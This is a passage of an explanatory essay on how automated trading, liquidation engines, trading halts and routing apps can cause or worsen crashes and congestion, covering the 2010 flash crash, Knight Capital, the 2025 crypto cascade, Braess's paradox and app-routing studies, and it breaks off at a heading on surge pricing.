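In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the E-mini market and contributing to the crash. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. Traders who saw these orders might expect heavy selling and lower their own prices, and Sarao could then profit from the movement. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

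*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) puts his profit on the day of the crash at $900,000 and notes the argument that he triggered it. He could have worsened the shortage of buyers by frightening some away. But unlike the mutual fund's sales, orders that he cancelled before anyone accepted them did not use up any offers to buy. Prosecutors also accused him of spoofing on many other days, when no crash followed. His guilty plea established that he had manipulated the market, but not how much of the fall he caused. The regulators' 2010 report did not mention him.

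### Many exchanges and late prices

US shares trade on many exchanges, and on 6 May the exchanges responded differently. The "speed bumps" on the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices moved too far, while other exchanges kept trading. Some people told the regulators that this made the fall worse, because traders sent their orders to places with fewer buyers. Others thought the pauses helped by giving buyers time to arrive. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges had also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the main exchange for ETFs, under a rule that let them bypass an exchange that was repeatedly slow to respond.

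Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, argue that arbitrage between markets broke down. Normally, if E-minis become cheaper than the equivalent ETF, arbitrageurs buy the E-minis and sell the ETF, so a seller in Chicago is indirectly selling to buyers in New York. If arbitrage stops, the seller has to rely on buyers in Chicago, and the sale can become extremely expensive. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Their explanation would help explain why a large but not unusual sale did so much damage.

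Some public price feeds for shares listed in New York were delayed that afternoon, which may have made the crash worse. The regulators did not think this was the main cause, partly because the fastest firms bought price data directly from the exchanges. But some firms compared this data with the public feeds to check for errors, and a mismatch could make them stop trading.

*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) surveys other explanations that do not depend on faulty data. Cespa and Foucault argue that traders judge what an asset is worth partly from the prices of other assets. When few people are trading an asset, its price becomes a less reliable guide, so market makers in related assets become more cautious, and the prices of those assets become less reliable too. Easley and colleagues found signs that, in the hours before the crash, market makers were increasingly trading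 with better-informed traders, which would have given them a reason to leave the market. These explanations could hold even if the mutual fund's sale started the final plunge.

### A correlated failure without a coordinator

The market makers withdrew without anyone telling them to. Their programs belonged to competing firms but had similar risk limits and were reacting to the same falling prices. When one program stopped buying, the next sale moved the price further, which could push another past its limit.

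Suppose ten firms are each willing to buy 1,000 shares, but all stop buying if the price falls by 5%. Together they would buy 10,000 shares after a 4.9% fall but none after a 5% fall. If their limits were spread evenly between 2% and 20%, some firms would stop buying sooner, but most would still be buying after a 5% fall. It is unclear how closely the real limits matched. Many firms paused at around the same time, but others kept trading.

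This description fits the stock market better than the E-mini. The fast traders in Chicago mostly kept trading, but they were limited by the small number of contracts they were willing to hold. In both markets, each firm was protecting itself sensibly. A specialist would have had to keep buying, although enough selling could have exhausted the specialist's money.

The Chicago exchange's pause stopped every E-mini trader at once, which no trading firm could have done by itself. When a firm stopped trading on its own, the market had one fewer buyer.

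## Do market crashes differ when people make the market?

Human market makers do not prevent crashes. On 19 October 1987, when specialists made the market on the New York floor, the Dow fell by 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall. In May 2010, when programs made most of the market, share prices fell much less and recovered the same afternoon. It is harder to tell whether human market makers make crashes milder, because each crash began with different news and a different amount of selling.

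### October 1987

Much of the selling in 1987 followed a shared rule. To limit their losses, funds with *portfolio insurance* sold shares or index futures as prices fell. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) found that the typical formula required a fund to sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. When many funds do this, their sales push prices down further, and the formula then requires more sales.

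By the evening of Friday 16 October, the market had fallen about 10% in three days. Funds with portfolio insurance held at least $60 billion of shares, so they should already have sold $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could see that the funds were behind and sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. On Monday the insured funds sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, and three of the firms managing them also sold nearly $2 billion of shares directly. These sales were still a small fraction of what the formulas required.

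Insured funds held only about 2–3% of the value of US shares, but other investors could not easily tell whether a seller was following a formula or had bad news about the companies. Jacobs Levy's *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* describes a model by the economists Gennotte and Leland in which insured funds with 5% of the market can set off a 30% fall if nobody else knows about their selling plans.

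Specialists resisted the fall at first. They bought heavily in the first hour and a half on Monday, and over the whole day they bought $486 million more in shares than they sold. That was about a twelfth of the insured funds' sales. The Task Force estimated that all specialists together could have bought at most $3 billion of shares that morning, and the four largest sellers alone sold $2.85 billion.

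Some specialists made matters worse. In a sample of 50 large stocks, 30% of specialists sold more than they bought on Monday. The Task Force examined 31 stocks in more detail and judged that on Monday specialists had generally worked against price swings in 18 of them and reinforced the swings in eight. For Tuesday, it counted 12 stocks in each group. Specialists sold more than $450 million of shares on Tuesday, nearly as much as they had bought on Monday. About a third of the specialists in the 50-stock sample opened their stocks well above Monday's closing prices, and the prices then dropped back. The Task Force called these openings "apparent misjudgments", but a specialist left with unwanted shares from Monday would have gained by selling them at a high opening price.

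The Task Force thought no realistic amount of money could have let specialists stop the fall, but it also found that some had performed poorly by any standard. The NYSE and the American Stock Exchange later took stocks away from specialists who performed poorly, according to a statement in the SEC Historical Society's archive (1988).

Several market makers competed in each Nasdaq stock, and none had a duty to keep prices orderly. During the crash some formally withdrew and others stopped answering their telephones. Nasdaq's automatic systems for small orders also shut down in many stocks, to protect market makers from trading at inconsistent prices. On Tuesday these systems were unable to trade the 50 largest Nasdaq stocks about 53% of the time. People with no duty to trade behaved much like the programs that paused in 2010. Whether market makers have such a duty, and enough money to carry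 it out, may matter more than whether they are human.

The speed of selling may matter too. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) used a model to predict how far prices fall when investors sell a given amount. The main crash of 1987 roughly matched the prediction, so there is no sign that specialists softened it much. Prices fell somewhat more than predicted in the 2010 flash crash and in a separate flash crash in 1987, and Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that investors may have sold too quickly. In 1929 prices fell somewhat less than predicted, perhaps because investors sold more slowly.

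### When the floor closed

The pandemic later provided something closer to an experiment. NYSE closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020, after two people there tested positive for COVID-19, and trading continued electronically. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared NYSE shares with shares on Nasdaq, which has no floor. If the gap between buying and selling prices widened by five cents on NYSE and by three cents for similar Nasdaq shares, this method would attribute the extra two cents to the closure.

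They found that the gap did widen more on NYSE and prices became less accurate. The University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) puts the increase in pricing errors at 2–6%. NYSE reopened in stages, with about 80 floor brokers returning on 26 May and some market makers on 17 June, according to SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*. Brogaard and colleagues compared these stages to find out why the floor had helped. They concluded that people meeting in person pass on useful information that algorithms lack, which is consistent with the specialist's conversation with the broker described earlier.

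The effect was modest, and it came from one closure in an extraordinary month. Comparing NYSE with Nasdaq removes the effect of events that hit both exchanges equally, but the pandemic may have affected them differently. The staff also had only a few days' notice, and an exchange that had planned for years to operate without a floor might have coped better. The study measured how well the market worked over weeks, so it cannot show whether people on the floor would have limited a sudden crash.

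*Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) found that one part of the market, the auction that sets each share's final price of the day, improved during the same closure. On the NYSE, most traders had to submit their auction orders by 3:50 p.m., but floor brokers could add or cancel orders until ten seconds before the market closed at 4:00. The exchange published forecasts of the auction's result but left the brokers' orders out until 3:55.

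With the brokers gone, the volume forecast at 3:55 rose from 56% to 84% of the final amount, and the error in the forecast price fell by about 31%. Nasdaq's auctions did not change significantly, and NYSE's improvement disappeared when the brokers came back. An early version of the Brogaard study, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found the floor most useful around the opening and closing auctions. Both results could be right, since the studies measured different things. Floor brokers may help their customers and improve trading around the auction while leaving everyone else less informed about the auction itself.

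Automation has sometimes made ordinary trading cheaper. In early 2003, NYSE began to replace the prices that specialists published by hand with prices that updated automatically, in some stocks before others. Programs could then follow the market more closely, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, particularly for large companies. Specialists were still there, but NYSE later let programs match most orders, and Hendershott and Moulton found that the gap then widened. Programs may lower costs when they work alongside people, and costs may rise when an exchange removes people from a market still designed around them. But these results all come from one exchange, and they concern everyday costs, which can be low even in a market that runs out of buyers on a bad day.

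### Knight Capital

Programs can also fail in ways that people could not. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). The loss nearly bankrupted the firm.

Knight's router was a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician copied new code to the router's servers but missed one, and nobody checked, according to Feldman, in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The old code on that server had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but Knight had since moved the counting to another part of the program and never retested the old code. Orders for a new NYSE trading scheme activated the old code. The router no longer detected when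 an order was complete, so it kept sending more, as UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* found that Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. That is about 19,000 trades per order, or 1,500 a second. Knight lost about $10 million a minute. A clerk could also have forgotten to stop buying, but would have made the trades far more slowly.

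People had several chances to prevent the loss. The SEC found that the router's software had sent staff emails identifying an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts. It also had no adequate check to compare orders about to leave the firm with those that had come in. Even a crude limit would have caught the fault, since 212 orders came in and millions went out.

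Knight's failure had a common cause inside one firm, and it could disrupt prices without other firms' programs sharing the fault. Knight's losses were largely gains for whoever traded with it.

### Forced selling in crypto

On 10 October 2025, a rule for selling after a price fall worsened another crash, this time in cryptocurrencies. Many traders were using *perpetual futures*, bets on a coin's price that have no end date. In an example from *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a trader puts up $1,000 to bet $10,000 that a coin will rise. If the price falls by about 10%, the trader loses the whole $1,000.

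The exchange's program closes a losing bet by selling before the loss grows larger than the trader can cover, so that the exchange isn't left with the rest. This is called liquidation. The sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next trader's liquidation. If there are too few buyers, the exchange can use *automatic deleveraging*, which closes the bets of traders on the winning side. Some of those traders may have been using their bets to protect against a fall in the price of coins they owned. Without that protection, they may sell the coins too.

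President Trump's announcement of a 100% tariff on Chinese imports triggered the crash. Bitcoin fell by more than 14% from that day's high, and on the Binance exchange a smaller coin called ATOM briefly dropped from $4 to a tenth of a cent, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. Almost no buyers were left, as with the shares that sold for a penny in 2010. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds* reports that exchanges liquidated at least 1.6 million accounts.

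Estimates of the amount liquidated differ widely. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) gives the usual figure, more than $19 billion in 24 hours. Amberdata's *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* counted $9.89 billion in 14 hours, 70% of it within 40 minutes. Researchers cannot easily resolve the difference because, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations.

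The data are better for Hyperliquid, an exchange whose account records are public. It closed about $2.05 billion of bets by automatic deleveraging, in an episode that *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) describes as concentrated in five minutes. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) reports that losing traders left a deficit of $304.5 million, and that Hyperliquid took $704.6 million from winning traders to cover it. The rule for sharing losses therefore cost the winners more than twice what was needed.

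It is still unclear how much of the crash the chain reaction caused. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) calls the process "subcritical", meaning that each forced sale triggers fewer than one more on average. Such a chain dies out by itself but can do a lot of damage first. SKrypto lists other suspected causes, including a deliberate attack and a lack of regulation of market makers. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* adds that frozen exchange websites stopped some traders from moving money to protect their positions.

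The funds of 1987 followed a similar rule but sold far more slowly than it required, and that delay probably kept billions of dollars of sales off the market. In 2025 the exchanges' programs made the sales, often before the owner could react. October 2025 was still the record, according to the August 2026 study of liquidation cascades.

### Do trading halts help?

Crypto exchanges generally have no market-wide trading halts. Stock exchanges adopted them after 1987, on the Task Force's recommendation. The Task Force argued that a pause gives firms time to check that everyone can pay, and gives buyers time to hear about the shortage and decide what shares are worth. Investors who buy when they think shares are cheap usually can't decide that in seconds.

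In the US, all stock trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, unless it is already late in the day. After a 20% fall, the market closes until the next day. Individual shares and funds have their own limits, based on their average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company the limit is normally 5% either way, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade between $38 and $42. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes on every exchange.

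The five-second pause in Chicago in May 2010 seems to have helped the E-mini. The halts of 20 October 1987 had a less lasting effect. That morning the NYSE had barred firms from using its electronic order system for their own arbitrage between shares and futures. With few arbitrageurs buying, futures fell 27% in just over two hours.

At 12:15 p.m. the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading. This kept most of the insured funds from selling, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. The funds still had reason to sell, so they began again when futures trading resumed, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. Shares recovered later that afternoon, after large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares.

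On 24 August 2015, share prices opened sharply lower after bad news about China's economy, and separate halts in many securities made matters worse. Trading was halted 1,278 times that day, affecting 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. An SEC commissioner cited an estimate that such funds accounted for about 85% of all the halts.

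That morning many stocks had not started trading, partly because people at NYSE still opened some by hand, and trading in others was paused. As in 2010, this made it hard for market makers to price funds that held these stocks. With few buyers, some funds traded far below the value of the stocks they held, the SEC's chair said in remarks quoted in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

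Price limits can also delay a recovery. Suppose a fund holds $100 of shares but reopens at $70, with a limit of 10% either way. Buyers can push the price up only to $77 before trading may have to pause again. The limit is meant to prevent wrong prices, but in this case it delays the return to the right price of $100.

The effect of a failure also depends on whether people can trade elsewhere. NYSE suspended all its trading for several hours on 8 July 2015 because of a technical fault. Other exchanges took over and there was no crash, but trading became more expensive. The SEC (2016) found that between 11:24 and 11:43 a.m., the average gap between buying and selling prices for NYSE-listed shares grew by 47%, which on a $40 share is an increase from about 7 cents to 11 cents.

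Market-wide halts stopped US trading on four days in March 2020. Each halt began after the S&P 500 had fallen 7%, and the index closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those days. The halts did not stop prices from falling further on at least three of the days, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

A trading halt with a known threshold can bring on the fall that triggers it. Suppose the market is down 6%, and trading will stop at 7%. People who need to sell today may rush to do so before the halt, and if enough of them do, they push the market to 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect. In a 1994 model, the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed that the rush can make prices swing more and a halt more likely. The effect is hard to measure because a market close to its limit is usually falling for other reasons too.

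China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes when a main share index had fallen 5%, and closed the market for the day if the fall reached 7%. The two limits were so close that investors had good reason to sell quickly when trading resumed after the first halt. The rule closed the market on its first day, 4 January. It closed the market again on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening.

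## Do routing apps make traffic worse?

Routing apps usually save time for the people who use them, but their effect on a whole city is much less certain. In models, the same app can shorten everyone's journey or lengthen it, depending on the roads and on what drivers would have done without it. Even accurate advice can make traffic worse, because the fastest route for one driver can slow down others. Apps can also make traffic worse when their information is out of date, reaches only some drivers, or sends everyone the same way.

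### The fastest route for each driver

Traffic is in *user equilibrium* when no driver can save time by switching routes while everyone else stays put. It is at the *system optimum* when the average travel time is as low as possible. The two can differ because a driver who joins a busy road delays other people but has no reason to count that delay when choosing a route.

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every journey longer. Suppose 4,000 cars travel from Start to End each morning, through either town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. On the route through B, a wide 45-minute road comes first and a narrow one second. The cars split evenly, so each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, and everyone's journey takes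 65 minutes.

Now the government builds a link between A and B that takes no time to cross. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, the narrow road from Start to A takes only 40 minutes, so going through A is always a faster way to reach B than the 45-minute road. For the same reason, a driver at A saves time by crossing the link and taking the second narrow road. All 4,000 drivers end up going from Start to A to B to End, which takes 80 minutes, and anyone who went back to an old route would need 85.

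In the system optimum with the link open, 500 drivers use it and the others split between the old routes. The 500 would take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would take 67.5, for an average of about 64.7. But each of the 3,500 could save 22.5 minutes by using the link. A correlated equilibrium, in which every driver gains by following private advice, can't help because the link is faster whatever other drivers do. The government would have to close the link, charge for it, or be able to order cars to take particular routes.

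The *price of anarchy* is the average journey time in user equilibrium divided by the average at the system optimum. In this example it is about 1.24. If the travel time on every road rises in a straight line with the number of cars, the ratio is at most 4/3, however complicated the network.

A simple example reaches that limit. A thousand drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 60 minutes and a narrow one whose travel time rises in proportion to its traffic, from 30 minutes with half the drivers to 60 with all of them. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends 60 minutes. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be 45 minutes.

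Real roads slow down more sharply as they fill up. In a formula traffic engineers often use, delay grows with the fourth power of traffic, and the limit is then about 2.15. These are worst cases, so they don't measure how much time a typical city loses.

### What changes as more drivers use apps

Drivers without an app often stay on the main road even when another route is faster. In his Berkeley doctoral thesis, *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, Cabannes (2022) proved that in his model, the time the average driver could save by switching to the fastest route shrinks to zero as more people use apps. Apps therefore move traffic towards user equilibrium, but this does not necessarily shorten journeys. In Braess's example, nobody could save time by switching once everyone was taking 80 minutes.

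Cabannes shows that routing apps can either shorten or lengthen journeys, using a smaller version of Braess's network with 100 cars and a link that takes a little time to cross. If drivers without an app know only the route over the link, they all take it, and each journey takes 4.25 units of time. Once everyone has an app, some drivers move to the other routes and the time falls to 3.75. If drivers without an app don't know about the link, each journey starts at 3.5 units, and this rises to 3.75 once everyone has an app. The app produces the same traffic in both cases, so whether it helps depends on which routes drivers took before.

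He also tested larger networks. In the simplest, demand is 20,000 cars an hour, and the routes are a highway with room for 6,000 and two side roads with room for 2,000 each. Drivers without an app never leave the highway. Travel times on the three roads become equal when 18% of drivers have an app, and a larger share makes no further difference.

Cabannes modelled the Los Angeles road network, with rush-hour trips between 96,077 pairs of places, and followed one popular trip from near Compton to just north of Burbank. App users had a faster route to themselves until about 35% of drivers used apps. At that point, that route was no faster than two others. *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) had earlier found that wider app use reduced both average travel time and total distance driven in another model of Los Angeles.

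The most detailed test simulated individual cars on and around Interstate 210, a freeway near Los Angeles, with more than 75,000 vehicles entering the area per hour. Cabannes varied the share of app users from 10% to 90%, but only among drivers making one particular trip. Travel times on the freeway and the alternative routes moved closer together as app use grew. But at a few levels, such as 30% and 90%, the time drivers could have saved by switching routes went up slightly. The simulated app recommended whichever route was fastest at that moment, without accounting for the other drivers getting the same recommendation.

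Alexandre Bayen, the Berkeley professor who supervised the thesis, has shown a simulation of a freeway after an accident. *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (Route Fifty, 2018) reported that when 20% of drivers in the simulation used apps, queues formed at the exits and added to the traffic on the freeway. Side roads have traffic lights and stop signs, so they can't absorb a freeway's traffic quickly.

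All these results come from models or simulations, and they depend heavily on the assumption about drivers without apps. Even without an app, someone who has driven to work for ten years probably knows a few shortcuts.

### Everyone gets the same advice

Suppose two identical roads lead into a city, each with a bridge that lets through 60 cars a minute. A hundred cars arrive every minute, so nobody has to queue if they split evenly. An app checks the bridges every ten minutes and sends everyone to the road with the shorter queue.

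In the first ten minutes, all 1,000 cars take the north road. The bridge lets 600 through and leaves 400 waiting, so the app recommends the south road. Over the next ten minutes, the northern queue clears and 400 cars are left waiting in the south, so the app recommends the north road again. The app correctly identifies the shorter queue every time it checks, but the queue still changes sides every ten minutes, and the last driver in each group waits almost seven minutes.

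If the app checked every minute, the longest wait would fall to 40 seconds, as long as drivers choose their road close to the bridges. If the roads split ten minutes' drive before the bridges, the app will keep sending cars north while hundreds it has already sent are still on their way to the queue.

Cabannes set his simulated app to update travel times every minute because he expected longer gaps to cause this kind of problem. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, found similar swings in a mathematical model where drivers with apps respond immediately to congestion and keep switching between highways. They proposed controlling how quickly drivers react. In the bridge example, the app could also assign each driver a road at random.

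In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of a small GPT model choose between two identical roads once a day for 60 simulated days. A road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone used it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey. Each agent could see its own recent journeys, and in three of the four versions of the experiment, all agents also received the same daily message.

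| Daily message | Average journey (minutes) | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Almost every agent changed road every day |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | Smaller swings |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 | Close to an even split |
| The same, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 | About 96% of agents used the same road |

The agents would have done better by tossing coins, which gives an average of 60.8 minutes.

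The warning seems to have made agents stay where they were because they expected everyone else to move. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any one of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. Few did, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days. Two other companies' models also avoided the recommended road more after the warning, but did not get fully stuck on one road. The same GPT model did not get fully stuck either when the researchers turned on its step-by-step reasoning.

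Warning only some of the agents worked better. In groups of 20, the average journey took 71 minutes when every agent received yesterday's travel times, and 65 minutes when five received the warning instead. The travel times drew slightly too many agents to the quieter road, and the warning kept some away.

People handled the same game well. In 12 groups of 20 people, traffic stayed close to an even split, whether they received the travel times or the warning. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The people's journeys averaged 44 minutes, and the agents' averaged 80. Real drivers have more than two roads and don't all receive the same message each morning, but a company whose cars all rely on one model could have a similar problem.

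### Telling drivers about more roads

*Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) proves that an app can make some drivers' journeys longer by telling those drivers about an existing road they didn't know about.

In one of their examples, with units converted to cars and minutes, drivers can reach a city by a direct road or through a village. A lane and a main road lead to the village, and a bridge and a bypass lead from there to the city. At first, 3,250 commuters know only the direct road, the main road and the bridge, while 1,000 locals know only the direct road, the lane and the bypass. Then an app shows the commuters the lane as well.

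| Road | Minutes with *x* thousand cars | Before the app | After the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct road | 10*x* | 2,500 cars, 25 min | 2,750 cars, 27.5 min |
| Lane to village | 5*x* | 1,000 cars, 5 min | 1,500 cars, 7.5 min |
| Main road to village | 7.5 + 10*x* | 750 cars, 15 min | no cars, 7.5 min |
| Bridge to city | 13⅓*x* | 750 cars, 10 min | 1,500 cars, 20 min |
| Bypass to city | 20 | 1,000 cars, 20 min | no cars, 20 min |

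Before the app, every driver takes 25 minutes. Once the commuters learn about the lane from the app, taking it and then the bridge looks like a 15-minute journey, so many of them switch. This slows down the lane, and the locals who used it move to the direct road. More locals join the direct road than commuters leave it. Traffic settles when every journey takes 27.5 minutes, so both groups lose 2.5 minutes because the commuters learned about the lane. Telling both groups about every road would not help, because all the routes now take 27.5 minutes.

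Braess's original paradox cannot occur on these roads because it requires a link that different routes use in opposite directions, like the one between A and B. The informational version can occur on many more networks. Acemoglu and colleagues identified exactly which layouts are immune and concluded that few real road networks are. On any other layout, the paradox occurs for some travel times. The proof does not show how often real traffic has such travel times.

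Live traffic information doesn't necessarily solve the original paradox either. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) found in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* that the paradox still occurred in simulations where drivers used information similar to what navigation apps provide.

### Side streets

Many residents complain that routing apps bring strangers past their houses. According to *Why traffic apps make congestion worse* (Sanders, 2018), by 2018 many towns were banning non-residents from some streets at commuting times, and people were putting up fake detour signs.

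Cabannes looked for evidence along Interstate 210. At two exits that Google Maps often recommended in 2017, evening rush-hour traffic leaving the freeway had grown to about 1.5 times its 2013 level at one exit and three times at the other. Between 2014 and 2015, journey times on four alternative routes rose by about 20%, or roughly five minutes, while the freeway journey stayed at around 15 minutes.

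Cabannes thought growth in local traffic was unlikely to explain the whole increase at the exits. But road sensors only count cars, so their data don't distinguish residents from commuters taking shortcuts or identify which drivers were using an app. Two local studies he cites estimated how much traffic was passing through. In Pleasanton, California, drivers passing through made up 84% of the traffic on one street in 2016. In nearby Fremont, 10% of the afternoon rush-hour traffic that would normally have used a freeway was on two local roads instead. People took shortcuts before they had apps, so these figures don't measure how much of this traffic was due to the apps.

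Leonia, a New Jersey town of about 9,200 people, became the best-known case. Its mayor said that traffic on Fort Lee Road rose from 4,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day between 2014 and 2017. In January 2018 the town closed 60 streets to through traffic at rush hour, which made it harder to reach and hurt local businesses. A woman from a nearby town sued, arguing that the closures violated the public's right to use the roads, and a state court struck them down that year. The lawsuit did not address whether apps had caused the traffic, and the traffic figures came from a mayor who was defending the closures. A bus killed a pedestrian on Fort Lee Road in 2014, but that was at the start of the reported increase, and there is no clear link to an app.

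The role of apps is clearer on Baxter Street in Los Angeles, one of the steepest streets in the US. Apps sent drivers up its 32% slope to avoid a bottleneck, and the drivers could not easily see oncoming cars. Some vehicles spun into gardens. In May 2018, two blocks became one-way so that through traffic could no longer drive uphill. An app that minimizes only travel time will not avoid a steep hill or a street with a primary school unless the hill or school slows drivers down.

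Routing apps can also endanger drivers by sending them to empty streets. The Los Angeles Times reported that during the Los Angeles wildfires of December 2017, police asked drivers to avoid navigation apps because the apps were directing people to empty streets in neighbourhoods that were on fire. Traffic there was presumably light because residents had left. The warning is good evidence that this happened, but it does not show how many drivers followed such directions or whether any were hurt.

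### The effect on a whole city

The strongest argument for apps is that drivers without them often choose badly. *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017) examined students' journeys in Singapore, which took 29 minutes on average. The median student could have saved 4 minutes 40 seconds by making a better choice. If an app found even part of that saving for each user, the time saved could outweigh a good deal of harm from congestion.

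*Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a simulation of traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that Google Maps users saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions. Users whom the app diverted from their usual route saved 12.5% of their time. The researchers worked at Google and used traffic conditions from the pandemic, when roads were quieter. Their estimates cover only app users, so they leave out any delay to other people.

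Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They got routes from several navigation services and increased the share of drivers following them from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors.

In heavy traffic, the services usually reduced emissions when few drivers used them, but the effect of wider use varied by city. In Milan, emissions were 19–22% lower when everyone used Google Maps or one of TomTom's services than when nobody did. In Rome, emissions were lowest when between 20% and 70% of drivers used a service, depending on the service. When every driver there used Google Maps, emissions were 2.2% higher than when nobody did, and with Bing Maps they were 9.1% higher. TomTom's "eco" service, which takes fuel use into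 account, followed a similar pattern to the others. A route that saves fuel for one car may not reduce the city's total fuel use if too many cars take it.

Cornacchia and colleagues also found that apps concentrated traffic on major roads, which is nearly the opposite of what residents complain about. In Florence, major roads' share of emissions rose from about 18% with no app users to 36% when everyone used TomTom's fastest-route service or a similar one. The difference may be partly because the simulated services used typical traffic conditions rather than live ones, so they could not send drivers down side streets to avoid an unexpected jam. For the same reason, the study can't show whether live advice makes traffic swing between roads.

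Apps could instead choose routes that are better for everyone. By 2017, Bayen was arguing that they should work together to send drivers along different routes. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González modelled a central system that planned everyone's route. They found that giving moderate weight to the common good was enough to save significant time.

If every car is routed to account for the delay it causes others, traffic reaches the system optimum. But *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) notes that if only some cars are routed this way, congestion can be worse than if none were, depending on the road network. A robotaxi company that routed its cars this way might therefore not reduce congestion, because other drivers could fill the space its cars left.

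Google has tested a modest version of this on real roads. Its researchers chose about 100 often-congested stretches of road in each of ten US cities. Over six months, they alternated between days when Google Maps worked normally and days when it steered drivers away from those stretches if another route took about as long. Comparing diverted drivers with others on the same day would have missed most of the effect, because every driver in a city shares the benefit when a road clears.

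Google's trial affected fewer than 2% of the trips observed. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, report that speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen stretches. Speeds also rose by about 0.35% across all the roads that gained or lost traffic as a result, or 0.5% at the busiest times, so the trial did more than move congestion elsewhere. Travel times fell by 0.7%, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026). That would save about 13 seconds on a half-hour journey. The effect was largest in cities such as Los Angeles, where the researchers targeted highways and speeds rose by about 4.6%.

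The environmental benefit is less clear. Arora and Kreidieh mention potential savings of thousands of tons of emissions per city per year, while SFGate reports about 1,000 metric tons a year, equivalent to taking roughly 200 vehicles off the road.

These gains might not last if Google diverted many more drivers. Bayen, who also co-authored the trial, warned that if traffic improves too much, more people will start driving and the roads will fill up again. A trial that alternates between days with and without diversions can't measure this well, because people who start driving to work will probably drive on both. Diverting more drivers would also mean using slower alternative routes, and people might switch to an app that offers a faster one. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the drivers or the cities about the trial.

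The trial is strong evidence that one version of a routing app can be slightly better for a city than another, but it did not compare either version with having no app. Nobody appears to have measured the net effect of routing apps for a whole city on real roads. This would be hard to do because researchers would have to turn off every app's live routing for everyone on some days, and drivers who have relied on an app for years may no longer know the routes they would once have taken.

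## Does surge pricing spiral?

With *surge pricing*, a ride-hailing company such as Uber or Lyft automatically raises fares when ride requests exceed available drivers. Higher fares should correct the shortage by discouraging some riders and attracting drivers. Surge prices show little sign of spiraling upward. When researchers tracked Uber's fares in Manhattan and San Francisco in 2015, most surges ended within ten minutes.

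A bigger danger than a price spiral is that fares stay too low at busy times. Drivers can then spend so long travelling to distant riders that the fleet carries fewer people. Drivers can also log off together to push fares up. Prices can spiral when sellers' programs react only to each other, as happened in 2011 with a biology book that reached more than $23 million on Amazon.

### Wild goose chases

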